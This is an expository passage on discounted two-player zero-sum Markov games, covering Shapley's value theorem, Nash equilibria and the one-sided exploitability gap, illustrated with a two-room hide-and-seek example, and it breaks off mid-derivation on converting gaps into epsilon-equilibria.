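# Approximate Nash equilibrium in discounted zero-sum Markov games, measured for one policy at a time

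## Discounted zero-sum Markov games and why they have a value

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is played in rounds over a set of states. In each round every player picks an action, and the actions and current state together determine the players' payoffs and the probability of each next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model for two players with opposite interests in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the "first general dynamic model of a game". Its special cases include the matrix game, the basic object of zero-sum game theory, which has a single round, and the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions whose consequences unfold over time, which has a single player. Today the model is common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error while interacting with each other.

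Shapley's main result is that a discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game has a value. For each starting state, this is the one expected payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. The value is a fixed benchmark for measuring any single policy.

### The model

The game has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each player. In each round, both players see the current state s and simultaneously choose actions, a for the max player and b for the min player. The max player then receives a reward r(s,a,b) between 0 and 1, the min player loses the same amount, and the next state is s' with probability P(s'|s,a,b). A reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

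We can assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 without loss of generality. Vrieze (1987) observes in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* that adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every discounted total, whatever the players do. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every total by the same number, so neither change affects which policies are better.

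A player may in principle let each choice depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy is much simpler: a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each state and ignores both the past and the date. Write x(a|s) for the max player's stationary policy and y(b|s) for the min player's. The payoff of the pair from state s is the expected discounted total

V^{x,y}(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ), starting from s,

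where r_t is the reward in round t. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), payoffs lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Computing the payoff of a given stationary pair takes only linear algebra, because the payoff from s equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected payoff from the next state, and that gives one linear equation per state.

Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, and Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, multiply every total by 1−γ, which keeps payoffs between 0 and 1 for every γ. When γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 on their scale is an error of 0.1 on the scale used here. Renault also calls 1−γ, rather than γ, the "discount factor".

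Most of the numbers from here on come from one small game. A seeker (the max player) and a hider each pick one of two rooms. If they pick the same room, the seeker receives 1 and the game ends. Otherwise, the seeker receives nothing and they play again. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The game has two states, "playing" and "over", and "over" pays nothing forever.

Suppose the seeker picks room 1 with probability q in every round and the hider picks it with probability h. They match with probability m = qh + (1−q)(1−h), and the payoff V from "playing" satisfies V = m + 0.9(1−m)V. Hence

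V = m / (0.1 + 0.9m).

### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

With only one round, the two-room game is a matrix game. The seeker picks a row, the hider picks a column, and the entry is the payoff to the seeker, which is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If each player must commit to one room, the seeker can guarantee only 0, because the hider may be in the other room, and the hider can guarantee only that the payoff is at most 1. Fixed choices therefore leave a gap between the payoff the seeker can guarantee and the upper limit the hider can enforce.

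The players can close this gap by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the max player uses the distribution u and the min player uses v, the expected payoff in a matrix M is the sum of u(a)M(a,b)v(b) over all action pairs (a,b). A seeker who chooses a row by tossing a fair coin gets 1/2 on average whichever column the hider picks, and a hider who chooses a column the same way concedes 1/2 on average whichever row the seeker picks. The value of the one-round game is therefore 1/2.

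John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same thing happens in every finite matrix game:

max over u of (min over v of the payoff) = min over v of (max over u of the payoff).

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the matrix, val(M). The left side cannot exceed the right, because a player cannot guarantee a payoff higher than the opponent can hold them to. The reverse inequality is the nontrivial part, and it has a short geometric proof.

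Suppose no mixed strategy guarantees the max player an expected payoff of at least c. Each mixed strategy u of the max player gives a list of expected payoffs, one for each column, and these lists form a closed, bounded, convex set. By assumption, this set is disjoint from the closed, convex set of lists whose entries are all at least c. A hyperplane therefore strictly separates the two sets, which means there are weights on the columns that give every list in the first set a smaller weighted sum than any list in the second. No weight is negative, because entries in the second set can be arbitrarily large and a negative weight would make some of its weighted sums arbitrarily low. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a mixed strategy v for the min player. The list with c in every place belongs to the second set and has weighted sum c, so v keeps the max player's expected payoff strictly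 below c. The min player can therefore prevent any payoff that the max player cannot guarantee, so the highest payoff the max player can guarantee equals the lowest cap the min player can enforce.

The argument for Markov games will also use the fact that if two matrices differ by at most d in every entry, their values differ by at most d. Raising entries never lowers the value, and adding d to every entry raises the value by exactly d. So if every entry of M is at most the matching entry of N plus d, then val(M) ≤ val(N) + d. Swapping M and N gives the reverse bound, val(N) ≤ val(M) + d.

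Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly to stationary policies, because it relies on an expected payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities, and V^{x,y} is not. The two-room game shows this. If the seeker always searches room 1, a hider who is always there concedes 1, and one who is never there concedes 0. A hider who tosses a fair coin every round concedes 0.5/0.55, about 0.909, rather than the average of 1/2, because the hider tosses again after every miss and is found the first time the coin picks room 1. A hider who tossed the coin only once, at the start, and then stayed put would concede 1/2, but that policy is not stationary, because the later choices depend on the first toss. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) point out in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that the payoff is in general neither convex in one player's policy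 nor concave in the other's, so standard methods for matrix games do not transfer directly.

### The local game and the Shapley operator

Shapley's way round this was to compress the future into one number per state. Suppose somebody hands the players an estimate V(s') of what the game is worth from each state s'. Then the decision in state s is an ordinary matrix game, the local game at s, with entries

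Q_V(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a,b) V(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s'. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write out the same matrix and remark that the sum involves only the states within reach of s in one step, usually a small part of the whole.

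By the minimax theorem each local game has a value. The Shapley operator T replaces the estimate at every state by the value of the local game there:

(TV)(s) = val( Q_V(s) ).

If one player has only one action in every state, the value of each matrix is a maximum or a minimum over the other player's actions, and T becomes the Bellman operator of a Markov decision process.

An estimate V is consistent when TV = V, meaning that the payoff the players expect from each state equals the payoff from best play in the local game there. It is not obvious that such an estimate exists or is unique.

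### Why the operator has exactly one fixed point

Measure the distance between two estimates V and W by their largest disagreement over all states, written ‖V − W‖. At any state s and for any pair of actions, the immediate rewards in the two local games are identical and cancel, so the entries differ by

γ · | Σ P(s'|s,a,b) (V(s') − W(s')) | ≤ γ‖V − W‖,

because an average of disagreements cannot exceed the largest of them. The two matrices at s therefore differ by at most γ‖V − W‖ in every entry, and by the fact about matrix values above, their values do too. This holds at every state at once, which gives

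‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

An operator with this property is a contraction. Start from any estimate V₀ and apply T repeatedly to get V₁, V₂ and so on. Each step is at most γ times as long as the one before, so the steps have a finite total length and the sequence settles on a limit, which T leaves unchanged. There cannot be a second fixed point: if TV = V and TW = W, then ‖V − W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖, which with γ below 1 forces V = W. Call the unique fixed point V*. (Repeated application of T is also a practical way to compute V*.)

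In the two-room game the estimate for "over" has to be 0, and the local game in the state "playing" is as follows.

| | Hider in room 1 | Hider in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker in room 1 | 1 | 0.9V |
| Seeker in room 2 | 0.9V | 1 |

A fair coin gives either player the average of the two different entries, whatever the other does. The value of the matrix is thus (1 + 0.9V)/2, and the fixed point solves

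V = (1 + 0.9V)/2, so 0.55V = 0.5 and V* = 10/11, about 0.909.

Starting from V = 0, applying T once gives 0.5 and applying it twice gives 0.725. These are the values of the game if it ends after one or two rounds.

The value of a Markov game can be irrational even when every reward, probability and discount in the game is rational. Renault solves a close relative of this game in which one of the four combinations of actions leads to another round, two settle the game at 1 and the last settles it at 0. Its value satisfies V = 1/(2 − γV), so V = 1/(1 + √(1−γ)), which is irrational at γ = 0.9 and roughly 0.760. Vrieze gives another example. No finite sequence of additions, multiplications and divisions on the game's data can produce such a value exactly, so Markov games in general require some approximation even when the players know all the rules.

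### Why the fixed point is the value of the game

So far V* is only the solution of an equation. We must still show that each player can guarantee this value in the full game against an opponent who may use any strategy.

Let x* be the stationary policy that plays, in each state s, an optimal mixed strategy for the local game Q_{V*}(s). Let the min player do anything whatever, including using rules that depend on the whole history. After any history that ends in state s_t, the min player's next move is still some distribution over actions, chosen without sight of the max player's. The local guarantee applies to it:

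E( r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}) | history ) ≥ V*(s_t).

Multiply by γ^t, take expectations and rearrange:

E(γ^t r_t) ≥ E(γ^t V*(s_t)) − E(γ^{t+1} V*(s_{t+1})).

Adding these inequalities for rounds 0 to n−1 gives the expected discounted reward of the first n rounds on the left. The terms on the right cancel to leave V*(s₀) − γ^n E(V*(s_n)). As n grows, the last term vanishes because V* is bounded and γ^n goes to 0. So x* guarantees an expected discounted reward of at least V*(s₀) from every starting state. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that y*, which plays optimally for the min player in each local game, keeps this reward to at most V*(s₀) whatever the max player does.

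Both guarantees equal V*, so V* is the value of the game and x* and y* are optimal. This proof is essentially Sorin's. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), follows Shapley's original proof, in which the game stops after t rounds and the players are paid V* of the state they have reached. In that shortened game x* secures V* exactly, and removing the final payment changes the total by an amount that tends to zero as t grows.

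Neither player gains anything from memory, which simplifies the problem because the set of history-dependent strategies is very large. Randomisation, however, is necessary. In a Markov decision process, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state, but a seeker who did this in hide-and-seek would never find a hider who knew the policy.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

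In Shapley's model, rewards are added up without discounting, and every round has a positive probability of ending the game, whatever the players do. Vrieze shows that such a game is equivalent to a discounted one in which the discount may vary with the state and the actions. Conversely, a constant discount factor γ can be read as the probability that play continues after each round. A reward t rounds ahead is then weighted by γ^t, the probability that play lasts that long. With γ = 0.9, a game with no other ending lasts ten rounds on average. Daskalakis and colleagues state their results for games that stop at random, with a lower bound ζ on the stopping probability, and 1/ζ in such results corresponds to 1/(1−γ) in the discounted version.

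In the two-room game, this reading means that the seeker has to give up with probability 0.1 after each miss. If both players toss coins, a round ends in a match with probability 0.5 and in the seeker giving up with probability 0.05. The seeker therefore finds the hider before having to give up with probability 0.5/0.55 = 10/11, which is again the value of the game.

The proof used γ < 1 twice, to get a single fixed point and to make the leftover term vanish. A well-known game called the Big Match shows that this condition is more than a convenience. In each round, the max player either waits or commits, while the opponent picks left or right. Waiting gives a reward of 0 against left and 1 against right, and the game continues. Committing fixes the reward in every round from then on, at 1 if the opponent picks left in that round and at 0 if the opponent picks right. With total discounted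 rewards multiplied by 1−γ, Renault gives the value as 1/2 for every discount factor. Solving the local game shows that the max player should commit with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) in each round, which is 1/11 at γ = 0.9.

As γ approaches 1, that probability falls to 0 and the policy approaches waiting forever, which earns nothing against an opponent who always picks left. When the payoff is the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, the game still has value 1/2, but Vrieze shows that no policy based only on the current state and time step guarantees the max player more than 0. So the guarantee that optimal stationary policies exist in discounted games does not necessarily hold when the players add up their rewards differently.

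### Nash equilibrium, and why equilibria can exchange parts

Much of the literature states the same solution in terms of pairs. A pair of policies (x*, y*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, writes this as two inequalities, which have to hold for every state s and all stationary policies x and y:

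V^{x,y*}(s) ≤ V^{x*,y*}(s) ≤ V^{x*,y}(s).

On the left, the max player deviates and gains nothing, and on the right, the min player deviates and the payoff does not fall. Considering only stationary policies loses no generality. Vrieze proves that against a fixed stationary policy the other player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic stationary policy does as well as any history-dependent policy.

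The two optimal policies from the previous argument form a Nash equilibrium, since x* guarantees at least V* and y* concedes at most V*. Conversely, in any equilibrium (x*, y*), the right-hand inequality means that x* guarantees the equilibrium payoff, and the left-hand one means that y* concedes no more than that. Both policies must therefore be optimal, and every equilibrium has the same payoff, V*, from a given state.

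In the two-room game, when either player tosses a fair coin, the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever the other does, so both inequalities hold with equality at 10/11.

A game may have several equilibria, and in the zero-sum case their parts are interchangeable. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) both be equilibria. Applying the inequalities of each in turn gives, at every state,

V^{x₁,y₁} ≤ V^{x₁,y₂} ≤ V^{x₂,y₂} ≤ V^{x₂,y₁} ≤ V^{x₁,y₁}.

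The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all the payoffs in it are equal. The pair (x₁, y₂) is therefore also an equilibrium, because no x earns a higher payoff against y₂ than x₂ does, no y gives a lower payoff against x₁ than y₁ does, and both of those payoffs equal V^{x₁,y₂}.

Games without opposed interests lack this property. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Whether "keep left" is a good policy therefore depends on which equilibrium the other driver has chosen. In a zero-sum Markov game, a max player with an optimal policy doesn't need to know which equilibrium the opponent has chosen, or whether the opponent is playing an equilibrium at all, so it makes sense to call x optimal without mentioning any y.

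## Stating the objective: game value minus worst-case value

An optimal policy guarantees the max player V* against every opponent. Most policies that people compute or train guarantee less, and Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, take the difference as the number to make small. For a policy x it is

V*(ρ) − inf_y V^{x,y}(ρ).

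ρ is a probability distribution over starting states, and V(ρ) is the average of V(s) over starting states s drawn from ρ. The infimum runs over the min player's policies y, so the second term is the worst-case value of x. The difference is the one-sided gap of x. When this gap is less than ε, Zhao and colleagues call x a "one-sided ε-approximate NE" (Nash equilibrium).

Some opponent always attains the infimum, because the min player faces a Markov decision process when x is fixed. An optimal policy in that process is a best response to x, and the worst-case value is the payoff of x against it. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) also uses this reduction to a Markov decision process.

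The gap is never negative. Whatever x is, the min player can always fall back on the optimal policy y*, which holds the payoff to at most V*, so

inf_y V^{x,y}(ρ) ≤ V^{x,y*}(ρ) ≤ V*(ρ).

The gap is zero exactly when x is optimal for a game that starts from ρ, meaning that x guarantees a payoff of at least V*(ρ) against every y.

Because the definition takes the infimum over y, the gap doesn't depend on a particular opponent either, only on the policy, the game and ρ.

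The word "equilibrium" normally describes a pair of policies. The usual approximate version, for instance in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires the two players' gaps to add up to at most a given number. The one-sided version keeps only the max player's gap. Zhao and colleagues remark that a good policy for each player can be found by running their algorithm again with the roles switched, which takes twice as many samples in total.

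### Earlier forms of the same measure

In a Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. A Markov game often has no such policy, because policy x may do better than x' against one opponent and worse against another. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) therefore takes its definition of an optimal policy from game theory. It judges each policy by its performance against "the opponent that makes it look the worst" and chooses the policy that performs best by that measure.

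*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013; first appeared in 2002) uses this reading to define the value of a policy. The agent maximises its discounted return "in the *minimax* sense", and in the equation for the value of a fixed policy π, the opponent minimises at every step. The paper then bounds the distance between this value and the optimal one. That distance is the one-sided gap, except that both players make the first move freely.

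In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015) start with the value of the game at each state and subtract the policy's payoff against its "optimal counter-strategy". They call the difference "a natural measure of quality". Zhao and colleagues build their algorithm directly on the one in this paper.

Daskalakis and colleagues state the version for the min player. Their goal is a policy y with

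max_x V^{x,y}(ρ) ≤ V*(ρ) + ε,

They define this for the min-player, "and likewise for the max-player", and call a single such policy an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, without the word "one-sided". A reader therefore has to check the inequality to see whether a result concerns one policy or two. Their player 1 is the minimiser, whereas player 1 in Zhao and colleagues' work is the maximiser.

In the two-room game, a hider who picks room 1 with probability 0.6 does worst against a seeker who always looks there. The payoff is then 0.6/0.64, about 0.938, and the hider's gap is 0.028. A seeker with the same bias has a larger gap, 0.040, because a drop in the chance of a match lowers the payoff more than an equal rise increases it.

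### Why the worst case and not some other score

A simpler way to grade a seeker would be to play it against a hider and record the payoff. The table shows these payoffs for four seekers, each of which picks room 1 with a fixed probability q, against two hiders. It also shows each seeker's worst-case payoff, which occurs when the hider always stays in the room the seeker visits less often.

| Seeker's q | Against a fair-coin hider | Against a hider in room 1 with probability 0.6 | Worst case | Gap |
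|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.909 | 0.915 | 0.870 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.714 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.909 |

All four seekers score 10/11 against the fair-coin hider, even the one who always picks room 1 and would never find a hider who knew this. Against the biased hider their scores differ, but the higher a seeker's score, the larger its gap and the weaker its guarantee. The seeker with q = 0.6 is not optimal even though it scores 0.915, more than the value of the game. A payoff at or above V* against some opponent is therefore not evidence that the gap is small.

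In the first column, the fair-coin hider plays the equilibrium policy, y*. No policy can score more than V* against it, and every action that an optimal policy uses with positive probability is an equally good reply. A policy that uses only those actions therefore scores exactly V*, even if it mixes them in completely wrong proportions. A match against an equilibrium opponent reveals actions that are bad in themselves but not bad proportions, which matter a great deal when players move simultaneously.

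If a policy is graded by its average score against a pool of opponents, the grade depends on who is in the pool. Suppose half the hiders choose room 1 with probability 0.6 and the other half choose room 2 with probability 0.6. A seeker that always searches room 1 then averages 0.904, slightly below the 0.909 of a seeker that flips a fair coin. If three quarters of the hiders favour room 1, the first seeker's average rises to 0.921 and it ranks above the second.

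Littman's experiment shows the same thing with trained policies. Two players on a grid of four by five squares tried to carry a ball into each other's goal. Littman trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment, and two with minimax-Q, which solves the local matrix game at each step. All four won more than 99% of their games against a player who moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, where an optimal policy would have broken even. The Q-learning policies won none. One of those two had the best record of all four against both the random player and a hand-written opponent, which it beat in 76.3% of games. (A trained challenger need not be a true best response, so the real worst case could be lower still.)

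Stronger programs have followed the same pattern. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the poker programs Act1 and Slumbot were statistically tied when they played each other, with a difference of less than 20 thousandths of a big blind per game. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) Yet a method that searches for profitable replies to a fixed program won 1,300 thousandths per game more from Slumbot than from Act1. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), a program trained by standard reinforcement learning lost to a near-equilibrium player by only 0.72 in a small poker game, but its estimated losses to opponents tailored to it totaled 4.46 over the two seats.

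Go is the most striking case. The best programs play far above human level, yet researchers trained opponents that reliably beat them, so the programs' gaps were large despite their strength against ordinary opponents. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, and none stopped new opponents of this kind.

Training against assumed opponents tends to produce such policies because real opponents usually have a reason to behave differently, and in a zero-sum game the trained agent loses whatever they gain by doing so (Becker and Sunberg, 2025, *Simultaneous AlphaZero*). *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that evaluation against fixed baselines can also reward brittle agents that exploit the quirks of those baselines.

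### Which starting states count

The objective depends on where the game starts. One can require a gap of at most ε from every state, or average the gap over a distribution ρ of starting states, as Zhao and colleagues do. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) has separate names for the two, and calls an approximate equilibrium "perfect" if the bound holds at every state. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) likewise defines the approximation first for one starting state and then for all of them.

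The two options are closely linked. The min player's decision process has a single stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the gap at ρ is the ρ-weighted average of the gaps at the individual states. If the gap is at most ε at every state, it is also at most ε for every ρ.

The converse fails because the average gap can be small even when the gap in a rare state is large. Suppose the house in the two-room game also has a cellar with two rooms of its own. Play begins upstairs with probability 0.99 and in the cellar with probability 0.01, and nobody can move between the floors. A seeker tosses a fair coin to choose a room upstairs but always searches the same room in the cellar. The gap is 0 upstairs and 0.909 in the cellar, which averages to 0.009. The seeker therefore passes a test with ε = 0.01, even though it never finds a competent hider in the cellar.

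This only works because chance alone decides who ends up in the cellar. If every game instead begins upstairs, and the hider can use one round to take a staircase down to the cellar, the value of the game falls to 0.9 × 10/11, about 0.818, because the delay suits the hider. The worst-case value of the same seeker falls to 0, because the hider goes straight downstairs. The gap is now about 0.818, although ρ gives the cellar no weight. ρ describes only where play begins, so a state with no weight under ρ still matters if an opponent can steer play there. A best response may immediately exploit a weakness that rarely shows up in practice games.

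Perolat and colleagues cover both options and the range between them with one family of measures. They raise the gap at each state to a power p, average over ρ and take the p-th root. A higher p gives more weight to rare failures. In the cellar without the staircase, p = 1 gives 0.009, p = 2 gives 0.091, and as p grows the result approaches 0.909, the largest gap at any state.

Requiring policies to be optimal from every state also makes them safe to combine, with some decisions taken from one policy and the rest from another. Each such policy plays an optimal mixed strategy in every local game, and any policy that does so is optimal. Policies that are optimal only from the start of the game may not be safe to combine. For example, one may avoid a certain state and play badly if placed there, while another enters the state and plays well. A player who follows the second policy into the state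 and then switches to the first will play badly. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing algorithms, uses an example of this kind to show that a program can agree with some equilibrium at every decision and still lose heavily.

### Which opponents count

An opponent gains nothing from memory against a stationary policy x, so the infimum over stationary opponents equals the infimum over all opponents. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), which covers turn-based games, allows every history-dependent and randomised opponent from the outset. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) does the same for games with a fixed number of rounds.

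The choice becomes important once x itself uses memory, because the definition must then let the opponent use memory too. For example, a seeker might search room 1 in odd rounds and room 2 in even rounds. The best stationary hider chooses room 1 with probability of about 0.22, which lowers the payoff to 0.891. Measured against stationary hiders only, the seeker appears to have a gap of 0.018. But a hider who also counts rounds and always picks the other room is never found, so the true gap is 0.909.

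Programs that learn from one game to the next are an extreme case. The thesis evaluates them by their average payoff over a whole series of games, against an opponent who may exploit anything they do in response to earlier games. This in effect treats the series as one game and the program as a single policy for it.

The opponent's best response may use every probability in x, but it cannot depend on the current action drawn from x. Otherwise a hider could see which room the seeker had picked and leave it, and every seeker would have a worst-case value of 0. Becker and Sunberg warn that modelling a simultaneous game as one with alternating moves makes the same mistake, because it overstates how well the player who moves last can do.

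### Units

An ε is hard to interpret without the scale of the payoffs. The range of possible totals is 1/(1−γ), so ε = 0.1 is 0.1% of the range at γ = 0.99, 1% at γ = 0.9, and 5% at γ = 0.5. Daskalakis and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1 and assume a stopping probability of at least ζ, which gives a range of up to 2/ζ. With ζ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 is 0.05% of that maximum.

However, a gap stated as a percentage of the range can make a policy look better than it is, because the totals in many games never reach most of that range. The two-room game gives one reward and then ends, so its totals lie between 0 and 1, although the nominal range is 0 to 10. A gap of 0.1 is 1% of the nominal range but 11% of the game's value. In this game, a seeker meets ε = 0.1 with any q from 0.30 to 0.70, while ε = 0.01 requires a q between about 0.47 and 0.53. A reported gap is easier to judge when compared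 with V* or with the gap of a simple policy, such as choosing every action with equal probability.

### When only one side is wanted

Often only one of the two policies is useful. Someone building a pursuit drone has to program the drone but not the evader. This is clearest when the opponent is neither a person nor a program.

In a robust Markov decision process, a controller does not know the exact transition probabilities and wants a policy that does well under all the plausible ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the robust value of a policy as its lowest expected discounted reward over a set of possible transition rules. It then restates the problem as a game against "nature", which in each state picks a rule from a finite list, or a mixture of those rules, without seeing the controller's action. In the paper's example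 of stock control, the controller decides how much to order, and the list might hold one rule each for low demand, normal demand and the peak season.

A policy's robust value is its worst-case value in this game, and the best achievable robust value is V*. A controller policy whose robust value is within ε of V* is therefore a one-sided ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Nature's policy may be informative as a stress scenario, but nobody has to carry it out, so solving the controller's problem does not require perfecting it.

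The translation requires rectangularity, the assumption that nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. Without it, Li and colleagues note, even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the assumption can also make the worst case worse than the real uncertainty allows. For example, a planner may believe that demand is either low or high all year, while in the game nature can switch between the two depending on the stock level.

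Letting nature choose afresh in every round can cause a similar problem. Suppose the seeker is looking for a lost key that stays in one of the two rooms. Tossing a coin to pick the first room and then trying the other finds the key within two rounds, for an expected payoff of at least 0.95 wherever it is. Against a hider who moves, the same policy guarantees only 0.5, because if the first search fails, the hider knows where the seeker will go next and can avoid the seeker forever. Measured by the one-sided gap, this policy is far worse than tossing a fair coin in every round, even though the fair coin gets an expected payoff of only 0.909 when the key cannot move. The measure is right for the game as stated, so the modeller has to check that the opponent in the game can do roughly what the real uncertainty can do, and not much more.

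### The objection about weak opponents

Beating weak opponents by a wide margin does not improve a policy's one-sided gap. The optimal seeker earns 10/11 against every hider, even one who sits in plain view in room 1, where any observant player would find them at once and earn 1. According to the thesis, an optimal policy might not exploit any of an opponent's mistakes. The gap also cannot distinguish an optimal policy that exploits mistakes from one that does not.

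Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, measured how much equilibrium play can fail to win from flawed opponents. Their poker agent adapts to each opponent using the record of their earlier hands. In Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand against a range of deliberately flawed opponents, including some it had not met in training. A comparison agent, trained only by playing versions of itself, won about 0.5. Hiding the record from the adaptive agent cut its winnings by roughly half.

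To check that the agent had not become vulnerable, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium player and found that it came close to breaking even. This test, which the always-room-1 seeker passes perfectly, rules out some blunders but puts no upper bound on what a tailored opponent could win. Such an opponent could also exploit the way an agent adapts. For example, a hider could stay in room 1 for several games until the seeker had learned to look there, and then move. Nearly all of the flawed opponents in these experiments followed fixed policies, which Murgoci and colleagues list as a limitation.

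In the two-room game, against a hider who chooses room 1 with probability 0.6, moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.6 gains the seeker 0.006 but puts 0.040 at risk. Moving to q = 1 gains 0.028 but puts 0.909 at risk. Whether either move is sensible depends on how sure the seeker is about the hider, which the game itself does not determine. If the opponents are known and cannot react, as with a fixed piece of software, the average payoff against them is the better objective. The argument for using the worst-case payoff is strongest when opponents are unknown, can study the policy, or can choose whether to play. In the last case, the opponents most likely to play are those who have found a weakness.

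The gap can also serve as a limit instead of a score. A designer who expects biased hiders can decide how much guaranteed payoff to give up, say 0.04, and then consider only policies whose gap is at most that amount, choosing the one with the highest payoff against the expected hiders. In this example, that policy has a q of about 0.6.

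## From one policy to a pair: converting between one-sided gaps and ε-equilibria

The one-sided gap judges a single policy, whereas many published guarantees concern a pair. The most common of these is the ε-equilibrium, a pair (x, y) from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write this as two inequalities, which must hold from every state and for all policies x' and y':

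V^{x',y} − ε ≤ V^{x,y} ≤ V^{x,y'} + ε.

In an ε-equilibrium, the max player gains at most ε by switching to x', and the min player lowers the payoff by at most ε by switching to y'. A guarantee about the pair implies one about each policy, and guarantees about both policies imply one about the pair, but ε can double in the conversion. Two papers that both report ε = 0.01 may therefore have proved different guarantees.

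### The duality gap and its two splits

Fix a starting state, or a distribution ρ over starting states, and leave it out of the notation. For a pair (x, y), let

L(x) = min over y' of V^{x,y'} and U(y) = max over x' of V^{x',y}.

L(x) is the worst-case value of x, and U(y) is the most that y concedes to any opponent. The duality gap is the distance between them:

D(x,y) = U(y) − L(x).

The value of the game lies between the two, because no x guarantees more than V* and no y holds the max player below V*. Adding and subtracting V* gives

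D(x,y) = (V* − L(x)) + (U(y) − V*).

The first bracket is the one-sided gap of x and the second is the one-sided gap of y, so the duality gap is their sum.

The payoff V^{x,y} also lies between L(x) and U(y), since y is one of the replies to x and x is one of the replies to y. Adding and subtracting V^{x,y} instead gives

D(x,y) = (V^{x,y} − L(x)) + (U(y) − V^{x,y}).

The first bracket is what the min player can gain by deviating, and the second is what the max player can. The two gains therefore add up to the same total as the two gaps. Zhang describes the duality gap as the sum of the gains. Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, start from the gains and rewrite their total as the sum of the gaps.

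V* cancels when the two gaps are added, so we can compute D(x,y) from two best responses without knowing the value of the game. This helps because, as *Approximate exploitability* notes, finding V* is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy. Neither gap can be negative, so D(x,y) is an upper bound on each.

In the two-room game, if the seeker and the hider both pick room 1 with probability 0.6, the payoff is about 0.9155. This is between the seeker's worst case of 0.8696 and the hider's worst case of 0.9375.

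| | Seeker | Hider | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided gap | 0.0395 | 0.0284 | 0.0679 |
| Gain from deviating | 0.0220 | 0.0459 | 0.0679 |

The seeker has the larger gap, but the hider has the larger gain from deviating. A player gains by exploiting the opponent's policy, so the hider's gain mostly reflects the seeker's error. The hider's gain is the seeker's gap plus 0.0064, and the seeker's gain is the hider's gap minus 0.0064. The pair's payoff is 0.0064 above V* because both players favour the same room and so meet slightly too often. Both policies have gaps below 0.04, but the hider's gain exceeds 0.04, so the pair is not a 0.04-equilibrium.

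The sums are exact for a single starting state or a fixed ρ. Zhang takes the largest duality gap over all starting states, which can be smaller than the sum of the two players' largest gaps. Suppose again that the house has a cellar with two rooms of its own and no staircase. If only the seeker has the 0.6 bias upstairs and only the hider has it in the cellar, the duality gap is 0.0395 upstairs and 0.0284 in the cellar. The largest duality gap is then 0.0395, but the players' largest gaps still add up to 0.0679.

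### From single policies to a pair

Suppose x has a gap of at most ε, and let y* be any optimal policy for the min player. Then for all x' and y',

V^{x',y*} ≤ V* ≤ L(x) + ε ≤ V^{x,y*} + ε,

V^{x,y*} ≤ V* ≤ L(x) + ε ≤ V^{x,y'} + ε.

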